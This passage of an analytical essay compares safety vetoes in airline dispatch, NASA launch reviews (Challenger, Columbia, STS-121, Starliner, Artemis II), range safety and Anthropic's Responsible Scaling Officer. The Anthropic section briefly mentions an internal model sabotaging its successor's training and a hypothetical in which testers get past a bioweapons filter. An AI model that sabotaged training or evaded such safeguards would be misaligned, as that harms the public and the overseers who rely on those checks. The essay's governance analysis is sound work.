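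The mutual veto worked as intended in one respect, because the dispatch staff could argue for San Francisco but couldn't make the captain go there. It protects passengers when commercial pressure sways only the dispatcher or only the captain, but not when both want to keep to the schedule.

The FAA addresses this by advising airlines to separate business management from the control of flights in their manuals, and marketing and finance staff to stay out of safety decisions. This guidance covers only conduct, and a dispatcher still depends on the airline for pay and promotion. But the licence gives dispatchers a personal reason to refuse a flight they believe is unsafe, because by signing for it they would personally break a federal rule and risk losing a certificate they would need at any other airline.

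### Flying without a dispatcher's veto

In private flying, the captain alone has the final say, under the general rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. Many smaller American charter companies fly under a separate set of rules, Part 135, which doesn't require a dispatcher.

Larger charter aircraft come under Part 121, which calls their flights "supplemental operations". For these flights, the airline's director of operations takes the dispatcher's place and can delegate the work, but not the responsibility, to staff called flight followers. The captain can sign the release only when both the captain and the person exercising the company's authority believe the flight is safe, so either can block the flight before departure. But the company's veto belongs to a senior manager or that manager's delegate, who need not hold a dispatcher's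 licence.

The difference is larger in the air. On a scheduled flight, the captain may not continue if the dispatcher thinks the flight can't be completed safely, unless there is no safer course. On a charter flight, section 121.627 bars the captain from continuing only if the captain thinks so, although the director is responsible for diverting a flight that either the director or the captain thinks is unsafe. Charter captains must also collect the weather reports themselves.

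European Union rules likewise make the airline responsible for controlling its flights, but they don't require a licensed dispatcher to agree to each one. Airlines can employ dispatchers to plan flights and advise crews, and the captain decides whether to accept the plan. The airline decides whether its dispatchers have a right to be consulted or some stronger authority. European airlines have very low accident rates, so a dispatcher's veto can't be the only way to fly safely.

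Laster makes the historical case for dispatchers using postwar American charter companies, which saved money by operating without them. Five of their accidents between 1946 and 1954 killed 67 people. The crews had run out of fuel, overloaded the aircraft or taken off without checking the weather, and Laster argues that adequate dispatching would have prevented all the deaths.

A dispatcher might well have caught these errors, since fuel and weather are what dispatchers check. But Laster chose accidents with dispatch-related causes and doesn't compare the companies' accident rates with those of scheduled airlines. The charter companies also differed in other ways, and regulators let many of them operate before anyone had inspected them. Scheduled airlines with dispatchers had fatal accidents too, including some that the dispatchers helped cause.

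It is also hard to isolate the effect of dispatching by comparing safety over time. In 1963, after seven accidents had killed 255 people in two years, the FAA required charter airlines to use either licensed dispatchers or an approved flight-following system. It changed the rules for certifying and operating those airlines at the same time, so any later fall in deaths couldn't be credited to dispatching alone. Weather radar, which airliners gained in the 1950s, could also have contributed.

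Crashes are now so rare that they would be a poor measure even if the airlines were otherwise alike. Low-fuel landings and late diversions are more common. Comparing their rates on scheduled and charter flights over the same routes, in the same weather and with the same type of aircraft, would come closer to isolating the effect of the dispatcher's veto.

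## Go/no-go polls and range safety in space launches

Dozens of people can object to a rocket launch, whereas an airline flight needs only two people to agree. The effect of an objection depends on who raises it and when. A controller who reports "no-go" during the countdown stops it. If a safety chief objects at a review two weeks earlier, the launch may still go ahead. A range safety officer, who protects people on the ground, can hold the launch or destroy the rocket in flight, and the mission team can't overrule that decision.

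### The countdown poll

During the last planned pause in a NASA countdown, with about ten minutes left on the clock, the launch director asks the senior members of the team in turn whether they are "go" for launch. Those polled include the engineers responsible for the rocket, the weather and safety officers, and a representative of the range, the organisation that controls the area and airspace under the flight path. Each person answers only for their own subject.

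Most answers in a go/no-go poll depend on launch commit criteria, limits that engineers write down long before launch day. Each covers something the team can measure, such as engine temperature, tank pressure or wind speed. With a few exceptions, one long-standing rule in Florida forbids a launch for 30 minutes after lightning strikes within 10 nautical miles of the flight path.

Suppose the wind limit is 30 knots and the gauge on the launch tower shows 33. The weather officer reports no-go, and the launch director keeps the countdown on hold. If the wind drops to 28 knots while there is still time to launch that day, the officer changes the answer to go. Otherwise the team tries again another day. Senior managers can also waive a criterion, perhaps because two other gauges show that the first is broken, but they must agree on a reason and record it. A no-go is therefore a veto that senior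 managers can override, and the rocket stays on the pad until they do so or the officer reports go.

Computers make many of these decisions in the final minutes. Five times between 1984 and 1994, the space shuttle's computers shut down its main engines just after ignition, while the shuttle was still on the pad.

Launch commit criteria also sometimes block launches wrongly. On 29 August 2022 NASA called off the first launch attempt of Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon, partly because a sensor showed that one engine was too warm. Engineers later concluded that the sensor was probably faulty and the engine fine. The delay left the rocket intact, but launching with a real engine fault could have destroyed it.

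People can accept a no-go without much argument because they agreed on the limits when no launch was pending. The poll is much weaker against a danger for which nobody has set a limit.

### How Thiokol gave up its objection to Challenger

The people polled during the countdown assume that the vehicle is fit to fly, because managers have already settled that at a flight readiness review. There, NASA's engineers and its contractors certify the parts they are responsible for.

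The space shuttle Challenger had already passed its review when, on 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol learned that the temperature would fall far below freezing the night before the launch. Thiokol made the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters, which used rubber O-rings to seal the joints between segments. Rubber fills a gap more slowly when it is cold, and the engineers had seen hot gas get past the O-rings on the coldest launch so far, when the joints were at 53°F. That evening the company advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F.

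NASA's booster managers disputed the evidence, since gas had also leaked on a much warmer day. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch commit criterion on the eve of a launch. But his colleague George Hardy said he would not agree to launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto, as long as it kept advising against the launch.

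Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. The engineers repeated their objection. The most senior manager then told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers decided among themselves to recommend the launch. NASA asked for the new recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, so a vice-president in Utah signed and faxed it. The next morning Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

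A stronger right to object might not have saved the Challenger crew, because Thiokol gave up the power it already had. McDonald's refusal to sign also had no effect on the launch, because the company could choose who signed. The 1937 airline rules dealt with a similar problem by forbidding a captain to ask a second dispatcher after the first had refused.

The engineers later testified that they felt they were being asked to prove the launch unsafe, whereas earlier reviews had required them to prove a launch safe. This reversal matters when evidence is thin. Thiokol had only one very cold launch to go on and could prove neither, so the outcome depended on whether the default was to launch or to wait.

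The officials who gave the final approval never heard about the telephone call. The presidential commission that investigated the accident thought they would probably not have launched if they had known everything. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the call. The countdown poll could not make up for this because the launch commit criteria set no limit on joint temperature. NASA had a formal constraint against flying with the joint problem unresolved, but Mulloy, who had imposed it in 1985, had waived it for every flight since.

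### What NASA built after Columbia

A second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its way home on 1 February 2003, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had fallen off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

The board that investigated the Columbia accident thought the shuttle's managers had too much control over the safety requirements that applied to them. It therefore recommended an independent technical authority that had its own funding from NASA headquarters and no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority would grant waivers to technical requirements, and it would separately verify that each shuttle was ready to launch.

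NASA appointed technical authorities, who are senior specialists outside the chain of command that runs a programme. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* presents them as the response to the board's recommendation, and NASA (2013) traces its protection of dissenting opinions to the same investigation. According to the National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018), technical authorities get their powers from NASA's administrator, and their funding is independent of the programmes they oversee. They therefore have much of the independence the board wanted, but the administrator can still decide against them, as happened before the system was fully in place.

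### The launch of Discovery in 2006

In June 2006 NASA was preparing the shuttle Discovery for STS-121, the second flight since the loss of Columbia. Engineers were worried about the ice-frost ramps, 37 small pieces of foam that keep ice from forming on brackets along the fuel tank. The heaviest piece known to have come off a ramp weighed 0.121 pounds, compared with 1.67 pounds for the piece that fatally damaged Columbia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*.

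At the two-day readiness review, Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, voted to wait until NASA had redesigned the ramps. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reports that a review panel had also recommended against flying with the ramps as they were, and that a group of propulsion engineers from three NASA centres called the risk "unacceptable". The engineers thought a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program".

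The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* (Harwood, 2006) reports that Griffin did not accept that the foam was a "probable/catastrophic" threat. Spaceflight Now describes the mission as the first shuttle flight with a part that NASA had formally classed as an unacceptable risk. O'Connor and Scolese recorded on the certificate of flight readiness that they did not concur.

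Their position was less absolute than the certificate suggests. In a joint statement published by NASA (2006), they said that foam might come off but that the crew could return safely. If foam damaged Discovery, the astronauts could wait on the International Space Station for a rescue. In SpaceRef's transcript of a briefing after the review, a NASA official said the two had been no-go in the poll but "do not object to us flying". O'Connor felt his superiors had heard him. *STS-121 Launch Dissent Stemmed From Risk to Shuttle, Not Astronauts* reports that he said he wasn't going to "lie down in the flame trench or throw down my badge".

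In effect, O'Connor and Scolese had an escalation-only right, and they used it about as well as anyone could. The person with the final say heard the objection before the launch, gave a specific reason for rejecting it, and left a record that named the dissenters. By contrast, in the routine overruling described earlier, executives never answer the objection.

The launch commit criteria affected the launch date more than the safety chief did. NASA called off attempts on 1 and 2 July because of the weather. Discovery lifted off on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July.

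### What a safe landing proves

The landing doesn't settle who was right about the ramps. O'Connor and Scolese had predicted that the crew would come home, so the outcome fits their view as well as Griffin's. The propulsion engineers' warning was about the life of the programme, not one flight.

The dissenters and Griffin disagreed about the chance of losing the shuttle. Suppose the dissenters put it at 1 in 20 and Griffin at 1 in 200, and an outsider thinks each side equally likely to be right. The chance of a safe flight was 95% if the dissenters were right and 99.5% if Griffin was. After the shuttle landed safely, the outsider should put the probability that Griffin was right at about 51%. Raising that to 90% would take 48 safe flights in a row, and the shuttle flew only 20 more times. NASA also modified the ramps in the meantime, so the later flights didn't repeat the same test.

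A loss would have been much stronger evidence. If foam from a ramp had destroyed Discovery, the same outsider should have put the probability that the dissenters were right at about 91%. That still would not have proved that Griffin made a bad decision, because a sensible risk can end in a loss. The asymmetry between the two outcomes can mislead an organisation, because managers who overrule a warning about a rare disaster will nearly always look right afterwards.

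Engineers and managers can learn more from inspecting the hardware than from the landing. If they disagree before a flight about how much foam the tank's ramps will shed, photographs of the tank can show whose prediction was closer, even if nothing hits the shuttle.

Griffin's decision also depended on the schedule. NASA needed the shuttle to finish the space station before its planned retirement in 2010, and Griffin argued that a delay in 2006 would increase schedule pressure later. An executive can reasonably weigh that pressure, which a safety chief is supposed to ignore. Whether avoiding it justified the risk depends on how likely a loss was, and the two sides disagreed about that.

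### Technical authority and formal dissent today

NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health. Under NASA's 2021 requirements for space flight projects, the senior managers in these fields hold their own review before a launch, so that they know enough to "either concur or nonconcur" when the programme decides to proceed. NASA's list of directives gave the requirements an expiry date of 3 August 2026, so the details may have changed.

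Under those requirements, a programme manager needs the relevant technical authority's agreement to accept a remaining risk to safety. If they can't agree, the dispute goes up both chains of command until somebody resolves it, and the administrator's office hears the final appeal. The technical authority's refusal is therefore an overridable veto. However, the manager may "proceed at risk" during the appeal after telling the next level up. While building a part during an appeal may only waste money, launching would make the appeal pointless, so the protection works only if everybody accepts that a launch has to wait.

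Any employee can also start a formal dissent, a serious disagreement that the employee thinks needs a prompt decision from higher management. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) explains that a dissent can go up level by level to the administrator, and the technical authorities guide it through the process. Together, the two sides normally write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. This makes it hard for a middle manager to soften the objection on the way up, as Google's reviewers suspected had happened to theirs.

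NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, which describes an earlier version of the process, sets three conditions for using it: the disagreement must have a sound rationale, it must be important enough for higher management to decide, and the employee must ask for it to go on record. Someone who thinks "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" doesn't qualify. By that standard, O'Connor and Scolese's position in 2006 was borderline, since they thought the launch should wait but accepted the decision to go ahead.

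NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel is an outside group that Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. According to NASA's summary of the panel's 2025 report, the panel listed technical authority among the connected sources of the agency's biggest challenges, along with the workforce, budgets and the way NASA buys spacecraft.

In May 2026 NASA announced that Amit Kshatriya, the associate administrator, would also serve as chief engineer (NASA, 2026). SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026) describes the associate administrator's post as the top civil service job in the agency. The Columbia board wanted the technical authority to have no responsibility for programmes' cost or progress, but the project requirements give the associate administrator a part in decisions about both. The same reorganisation reduces this conflict by having the directorates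 that run missions report to the administrator instead of Kshatriya. NASA said that combining the jobs would protect "autonomy in critical engineering decisions". But an engineer who disagrees with the associate administrator about a launch can no longer appeal to a separate chief engineer.

### Dissent over Starliner and Artemis II

A formal process helps only if people are willing to use it. In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station on its first crewed flight. Five of its thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time it could not move forward. Four later worked again, and the capsule docked. NASA brought the capsule home empty, and the astronauts returned in another company's spacecraft in March 2025.

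NASA published an investigation of the flight in February 2026, based partly on 66 interviews. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), thrusters had also failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights, and NASA had accepted the risk of more trouble "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". Some interviewees thought managers at NASA and Boeing presented data too optimistically, which discouraged dissent. One compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill". Some also felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had described the same reversal of the burden of proof 38 years earlier.

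Most of this testimony concerns the arguments over how to bring the crew home, so it is weaker evidence about the decision to launch. The cautious side won the main argument, and the astronauts didn't fly home in Starliner. The interviews still suggest that NASA reached that decision despite its meetings. Roulette, a journalist who covered the investigation, quotes an official saying there "wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams". NASA had a written path, so either the official didn't know about it or it didn't work under pressure. The safety panel blamed part of the confusion on NASA's failure to declare a mishap while the capsule was in orbit, since a declaration would have made clear who had to decide.

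The schedule may also have worn people down. For 41 months of the five years before the flight, the official launch date was less than six months away. A team that always expects to launch within six months has little time for a redesign, even if the launch is years away.

At the March readiness review for Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, Kshatriya asked whether anyone disagreed with the launch. KWBU's *Artemis II leaders unanimously vote to move forward with mission in April* (2026) reports that John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said the leaders then left "a little bit of quiet time" and nobody objected. Shuttle reviews were often fiercer. KRDO quotes former shuttle manager Wayne Hale, who recalled that a good one could last two days or more and include "sometimes acrimonious debate".

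Asking for objections and waiting is better than assuming there are none, but silence at the end of a long review can mean that the engineers have solved the problems, that they argued earlier, or that they consider the matter closed. The heat shield was the most disputed part of the spacecraft because the one on Artemis I had come back with unexpected damage. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut, attended a meeting about it at NASA headquarters on 8 January. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, he writes that the administrator, Jared Isaacman, opened the meeting by calling the decision to fly final, and that NASA did not let Camarda present his case. Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*, relaying an Ars Technica report, describes a more open meeting, with NASA engineers, qualified outside critics and two reporters in the room for more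 than three hours.

Both accounts could be accurate, since people can discuss a decision at length after it is made. An engineer who still had doubts in March would have known that the administrator had made up his mind in January. But independent experts had studied the damage, and some were satisfied. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, served on the review team. He said it was a "deviant heat shield", according to KQ2, but thought NASA understood the problem.

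After the flight, NASA (2026) reported that the heat shield had lost little material and had behaved as the ground tests predicted. This result supports the engineers' judgment more than a safe landing alone would, because they had made a specific prediction that could have been wrong. It doesn't show whether the review would have brought out a sound objection if there had been one.

### Range safety

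Range safety officers don't take part in these arguments, because their job is to keep the rocket from hurting uninvolved people. They aren't responsible for the mission's success or even the crew's survival. At Cape Canaveral they work for the US Space Force, which runs the range, and not for NASA or the company that is launching.

Before lift-off, the range can hold a launch for reasons that may frustrate the mission team. On 27 October 2014, NASA's range at Wallops Island in Virginia stopped the launch of an uncrewed Antares rocket carrying supplies for the space station because a sailboat had strayed into the danger area offshore. The rocket lifted off the next evening, but an engine failed about 15 seconds later and the rocket began to fall back towards the pad. The range safety officer sent a command to destroy it shortly before it hit the ground, and nobody was hurt.

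The decision to end a flight follows limits set in advance. Throughout the flight, computers estimate where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. Before launch, safety analysts draw lines on a map that this predicted impact point must not cross, with enough margin to keep debris away from populated areas. If the point reaches a line, the officer must end the flight. The officer also ends it if tracking fails and the rocket could have become dangerous without anyone knowing.

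Suppose the predicted impact point is three miles from a line that protects a town and is moving towards the line at a mile a second. The officer has three seconds to act, which is too little time to call the launch director, hear the case for letting the rocket correct itself and then decide. The people involved therefore have to settle any disagreement months earlier, when they draw the line.

Ending a flight means shutting down the engines or setting off explosive charges that split the rocket open. The propellant then burns or disperses in the air rather than on the ground. The space shuttle's boosters carried such charges even though astronauts were aboard. After Challenger broke up, both boosters kept flying on their own, and the range safety officer destroyed them about 37 seconds later.

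Many rockets now carry a computer that does this job. In February 2017 SpaceX's Falcon 9 became the first rocket to fly from Florida with an automatic safety system as its main protection. The computer calculates the rocket's position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, compares it with limits the range has approved, and ends the flight if the rocket breaks them. It reacts faster than a person and needs less equipment on the ground, but it also removes the last opportunity to argue for letting the flight continue. If the rocket has no receiver for commands from the ground, nobody, including the range, can override the computer after lift-off.

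An automatic veto still needs hardware that can carry it out. On the first flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the rocket tumbled out of control over the Gulf of Mexico. The automatic destruct system fired its charges as its rule required, but they were too weak, and the vehicle held together for about another 40 seconds. SpaceX had to strengthen the system before the next flight.

The range can grant exceptions to its own rules before a launch. In September 2022 a hydrogen leak delayed Artemis I on its pad. The range required periodic checks of the batteries in the rocket's flight termination system, and NASA could do them only by rolling the rocket back to its assembly building. NASA could not waive the rule itself and had to ask the Space Force for more time, which it got. The range's veto was binding on NASA because only people outside the agency could lift it.

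### The safety official at a commercial launch company

Companies that launch under an American licence must also have their own safety official, who has much less power. The current rule, section 450.103 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *System safety program*), requires the company to name a mission director, who is responsible for safety and gives the final approval to proceed. The safety official must have "direct access" to the mission director, may examine every part of the company's safety operations, and must report any problems to the director. The mission director must "ensure that all of the safety official's concerns are addressed".

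The rule gives the safety official no power to stop a launch. The rights it does give the official depend on what "addressed" means. Suppose the official reports that a backup radio has failed a test. The mission director could replace the radio, or could read the report, decide that the main radio is enough, write down why and launch. If the second response counts as addressing the report, the official has an escalation-only right with a guaranteed answer.

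An older rule, section 415.33 of the Code of Federal Regulations, dating from 1999, was slightly firmer. It required the safety official to report directly to the person responsible for the company's launches, who had to ensure that the official's concerns were addressed "prior to launch". That came close to a suspensive hold. The current rule omits "prior to launch" and requires direct access to the mission director instead of a reporting line. The omission may matter little in practice, since a concern about a launch can hardly be addressed after liftoff. The change in reporting could even help, because it is harder for the director to punish an official who works for someone else.

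The government can leave the official's powers so loose because other rules protect the public. The same part of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) limits the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public to 1 in 10,000 per launch, and the risk to any one person to 1 in a million. Suppose a new rocket has a 2% chance of failing near the coast, and such a failure would injure 0.01 people on average. The expected number of injuries is 0.0002, or twice the limit. Even if the safety official's worries don't persuade the mission director, the company may not launch until it reduces the figure, perhaps by closing a beach so that half as many people are at risk.

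### Why range safety can have the last word

A range safety officer decides only whether the rocket could hurt people outside the launch. Discovery's readiness review had to cover the ramps, the crew, the rescue plan, the space station and the shuttle's retirement date, and Griffin could reasonably think that O'Connor had left something out. A range safety officer judging whether debris will land on a town has much less to leave out.

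The officer can also measure whether a rocket has crossed a line, and two people with the same tracking data will nearly always agree. Readiness reviews rarely have numbers that good. When asked about the risk of Artemis II, Honeycutt said that NASA was being careful "not to lay probabilistic numbers on the table", because it had so little data. An officer with a binding veto over a question like that would have to rely on judgement, and others could fairly ask why that judgement should always override their own.

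Range safety officers also have little to gain from a launch, since their pay doesn't depend on whether the satellite reaches orbit. The Space Force as a whole has more to gain, because it buys launches for its own satellites and wants its ranges to handle many more launches. Florida had more than 100 launches in 2025, and a range that delayed too many would face complaints from the companies and from its own commanders. Limits that everyone agreed on in advance protect the officers from this pressure, since they can cite the number when they stop a launch.

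A mistaken range safety decision also does fairly little harm. Holding a launch for a sailboat delays it by a day. Destroying a rocket is a much greater loss, but a rocket that has strayed far enough to threaten a town has usually lost its mission already. A readiness veto can cause a much longer delay. If O'Connor could have grounded Discovery until the ramps were redesigned, the wait could have lasted months.

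NASA could have tried to settle the argument over the ramps with a limit like the range's. It might have decided in 2005 that no shuttle would fly if a ramp could shed more than a tenth of a pound of foam. The 0.121-pound piece would then have grounded Discovery automatically. But to choose that number, the engineers would have had to agree on how large a piece the shuttle could survive and how often one would hit it, and they were still arguing about that when the readiness review began.

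## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

AI developers have much the same difficulty as NASA's engineers had with the foam, because nobody can yet specify exactly which test results would make a new model too dangerous to release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, states that the company can't give much detail in advance about the tests that will matter. Much therefore depends on the judgement of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who carries out the policy. Under Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, they make the final decision together, but the policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

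### From overseeing the policy to approving launches

Anthropic has rewritten the policy twice, changing the officer's powers each time. The table also covers the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body Anthropic set up with the power to choose some of its directors.

| Version | The officer's part in launch decisions | The board's and the trust's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Ensures that staff carry out the policy | Receive test results and a quarterly report from the officer |
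| 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | Approves relevant training and deployment decisions | Learn of a decision to deploy before the company goes ahead |
| 3.0 (from February 2026) | Approves relevant development and deployment decisions | Learn of decisions promptly after approval, and must approve some risk reports themselves |
| 3.4 (from July 2026) | Same as in 3.0 | Same as in 3.0, but the trust can also request an outside review |

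Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy relied on rules to stop dangerous work. If tests showed that a model was close to needing protections the company did not yet have, the company had to pause training. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. If a model had already passed the danger level, staff had to lock down its weights, and a group including the chief executive and the head of information security would decide whether to delete them. The policy didn't name the RSO as a member. The officer's job was to ensure that others followed the rules and to report any deficiencies to the board and the trust.

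In October 2024, Anthropic reported in its public log of changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy that its most recent tests had finished three days late and that some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the officer the duty of "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions". The officer would also review major contracts, make sure the policy had enough resources, receive reports of noncompliance and make judgement calls about what the policy meant.

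Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also gave the officer two powers that didn't require the chief executive. The officer could order a full assessment of a model that hadn't improved enough to require one automatically. The officer could also limit training when a model was only just below a danger threshold. The company could normally increase training up to fourfold before the next full assessment, measured by a combination of computing power and better methods, but the officer could set a lower limit until stronger protections were ready, which was a small power to hold back development. Neither power is in version 3.4.

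Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) changed what the officer must judge. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer paused while careless ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. It therefore separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't.

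Under version 2.2, the officer could object to a launch by pointing to a missing required safeguard. The officer can still do so in some cases, because Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. But for more advanced dangers, the officer mostly has to judge whether a model's benefits justify its risks. This judgment is more like the argument over Discovery's foam than a range safety officer's use of a line on a map, and a chief executive can more easily disagree with it in good faith.

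Over three years, the officer gained a right to approve launches but lost a written right to escalate to the board. Version 1.0 required a quarterly report from the officer, and version 2.0 required the officer to notify the board promptly of any noncompliance that posed a material risk. From version 3.0, that duty falls on the company as a whole, and only once it has substantiated a report of noncompliance. The list of the officer's duties isn't exhaustive, though, and nothing forbids the officer from still contacting a director.

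### Which launches need the officer's approval

Since version 3.0, the main document the officer approves has been the Risk Report, which covers all of Anthropic's public models and its riskier internal ones. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months rather than with each new model. If a report comes out on 1 August and the company releases a model on 1 October, the next report could appear as late as 1 February, four months after the launch.

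If the new model is significantly more capable than the models whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must publish a separate analysis of it. The policy specifies who approves a Risk Report but not who approves these shorter analyses. The October launch would therefore need the officer's agreement in advance only if the August report had covered the plans for it, or if the launch counted as one of the "relevant" decisions the officer must approve. The policy doesn't define "relevant". The officer makes judgement calls about what the policy means and could reasonably count any major release as relevant, but a chief executive could argue that a minor upgrade isn't.

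Internal use is harder to check from outside. A model that researchers use inside the company can cause harm before any customer sees it, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. When Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report must also explain how the company made any decision about internal use that earlier reports hadn't covered, and whether that decision still looks reasonable. Both checks come after staff have started using the model, so a check beforehand again depends on the officer's duty to approve relevant decisions.

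The officer also needs good information. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would criticize each Risk Report. In version 3.4, the company promises to solicit comprehensive internal feedback but no longer specifies that the reviewers must be separate from the people who wrote the report. However, at least 200 employees must receive the final report unredacted, and any of them might notice a problem the officer missed.

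### If the chief executive and the officer disagree

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model on 15 September. In the week before the release, testers get past the filter that blocks help with biological weapons in 2 of 50 attempts. The chief executive thinks the filter is good enough, but the officer refuses to approve the launch. If the policy creates a mutual veto, the model stays inside the company until engineers improve the filter or one of the two changes their mind. If the policy gives the chief executive the final say, the model goes out on 15 September.

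The wording favours a mutual veto. Each Risk Report goes to the chief executive and the officer for "final review and approval", and the two make the "ultimate determination" about any resulting deployment plans. Anthropic uses "or" where one person's view is enough. For example, a report counts as significantly redacted if it meets the definition "in the judgment of the RSO, CEO, Board, or LTBT" (the trust). Another clause requires "the Board and LTBT" to approve some reports. It would be strange to read that as letting the board approve a report the trust had rejected, and "the CEO and RSO" has the same form. The officer's separate duty to approve decisions would also mean little if the chief executive could go ahead without that approval.

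The main argument that the chief executive has the final say is that Anthropic's policy, unlike the American rules for medical research and scheduled flights, has no sentence forbidding a launch without the officer's approval. The policy describes the officer as "a designated member of staff", and staff normally accept the chief executive's decision unless a rule provides otherwise. One might also expect two people who must decide together to talk until they agree, and the more senior one to decide if they can't.

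Version 2.0 gave the chief executive some further support in a footnote, under which the company would follow the judgement of the officer or the chief executive where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous. Either could therefore interpret the policy, but the footnote did not settle whose interpretation would prevail if they disagreed. Version 3.4 does not include the footnote and lists interpretation only among the officer's duties.

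On the text alone, the mutual veto is the better reading, but the veto would be fragile. The policy has no rules on who appoints the officer, who can dismiss them or who sets their pay, so a chief executive who couldn't overrule the officer might be able to replace them. The policy is also voluntary, so the board can change it. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. If the board removed the need for the officer's approval so that one model could be released, it would have to do so publicly, because Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record what changed.

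The board might not hear about the disagreement in time to help. After the chief executive and the officer approve a report, they must share their decision and the internal feedback with the board and the trust. If the officer refuses and no report is approved, this requirement doesn't apply. Credit Suisse's committee had to refer a case upwards if its members disagreed, but Anthropic's policy doesn't require this.

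If the chief executive launched the model anyway, the officer or another employee could report a breach of the policy. Anthropic promises to investigate such reports and protect the people who make them. Anthropic tells the board promptly only if it substantiates the report and finds a material safety risk. Otherwise, it includes the report in a quarterly update. If the model were released on 15 September, the directors might not hear of the complaint until the end of the year. Most of this uncertainty would go away if the policy sent any disagreement to the board and put the launch on hold until the directors decided.

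### When the board and the trust must approve

For most Risk Reports, the board and the trust only receive information, and they now receive it later than they used to. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the officer had to share a decision to deploy with them "before moving forward". An alert director could have intervened at that point, but this wasn't a suspensive hold because the company didn't have to wait for the directors to discuss the decision. Since version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer have had to share their decision promptly after approving a report, and the launch no longer has to wait until they have done so.

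The exception concerns marginal risk, meaning the danger that Anthropic's models add to what other developers' models already pose. Suppose a new model could help someone plan a cyberattack, but two rival models can already do the same. Anthropic could argue that releasing its own would make little difference. If such an argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, so either can block it. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

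This is a well-chosen exception, because every developer in a race can make the same argument about the others, and all of them may then release models that none would have released alone. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument plays a major role. The board and the trust have to approve the report on the cyberattack model if it relies on the rival models, but the chief executive and the officer can approve it themselves if it relies mainly on Anthropic's filters and mentions the rivals in passing. The model and its dangers are the same in both cases, so how the staff write the report can determine who has to approve it.

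Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, strengthened the trust. The trust can now request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. The trust must also approve the choice of reviewers, whereas before Anthropic only had to consult it. An outside review is also compulsory when a report covers a model that has passed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out information a safety researcher would need.

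None of these powers lets the trust delay a launch. If the board and the trust receive a report on 1 October, the reviewers should have it by 8 October and comment by 7 November. Customers could be using the model throughout that time. Anthropic describes outside review as an experiment and hopes reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the trust consider a report.

The trust and the board are also not entirely separate from management. In February, the board included the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister, Daniela Amodei, the company's president (Chowdhry, 2026, *Anthropic Appoints Chris Liddell To Board Of Directors*). The policy doesn't require a chief executive who has approved a report to abstain from the board's vote on it. Anthropic announced that Tino Cuéllar, a trustee since January 2026, had left the trust to join the company. The trust will choose his successor.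 The prospect of a job can make any overseer slower to refuse, as in Landier and colleagues' model of a risk manager who hopes to move to the trading floor, though Cuéllar's move doesn't suggest that he went easy on Anthropic as a trustee.

### The people in the post

The policy doesn't name the officer or specify who the officer reports to. AI Productivity, a website that covers AI tools, reported in 2024 that Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan was taking over as RSO from co-founder Sam McCandlish, who remained chief technology officer. Both men therefore held a senior technical post while serving as RSO.

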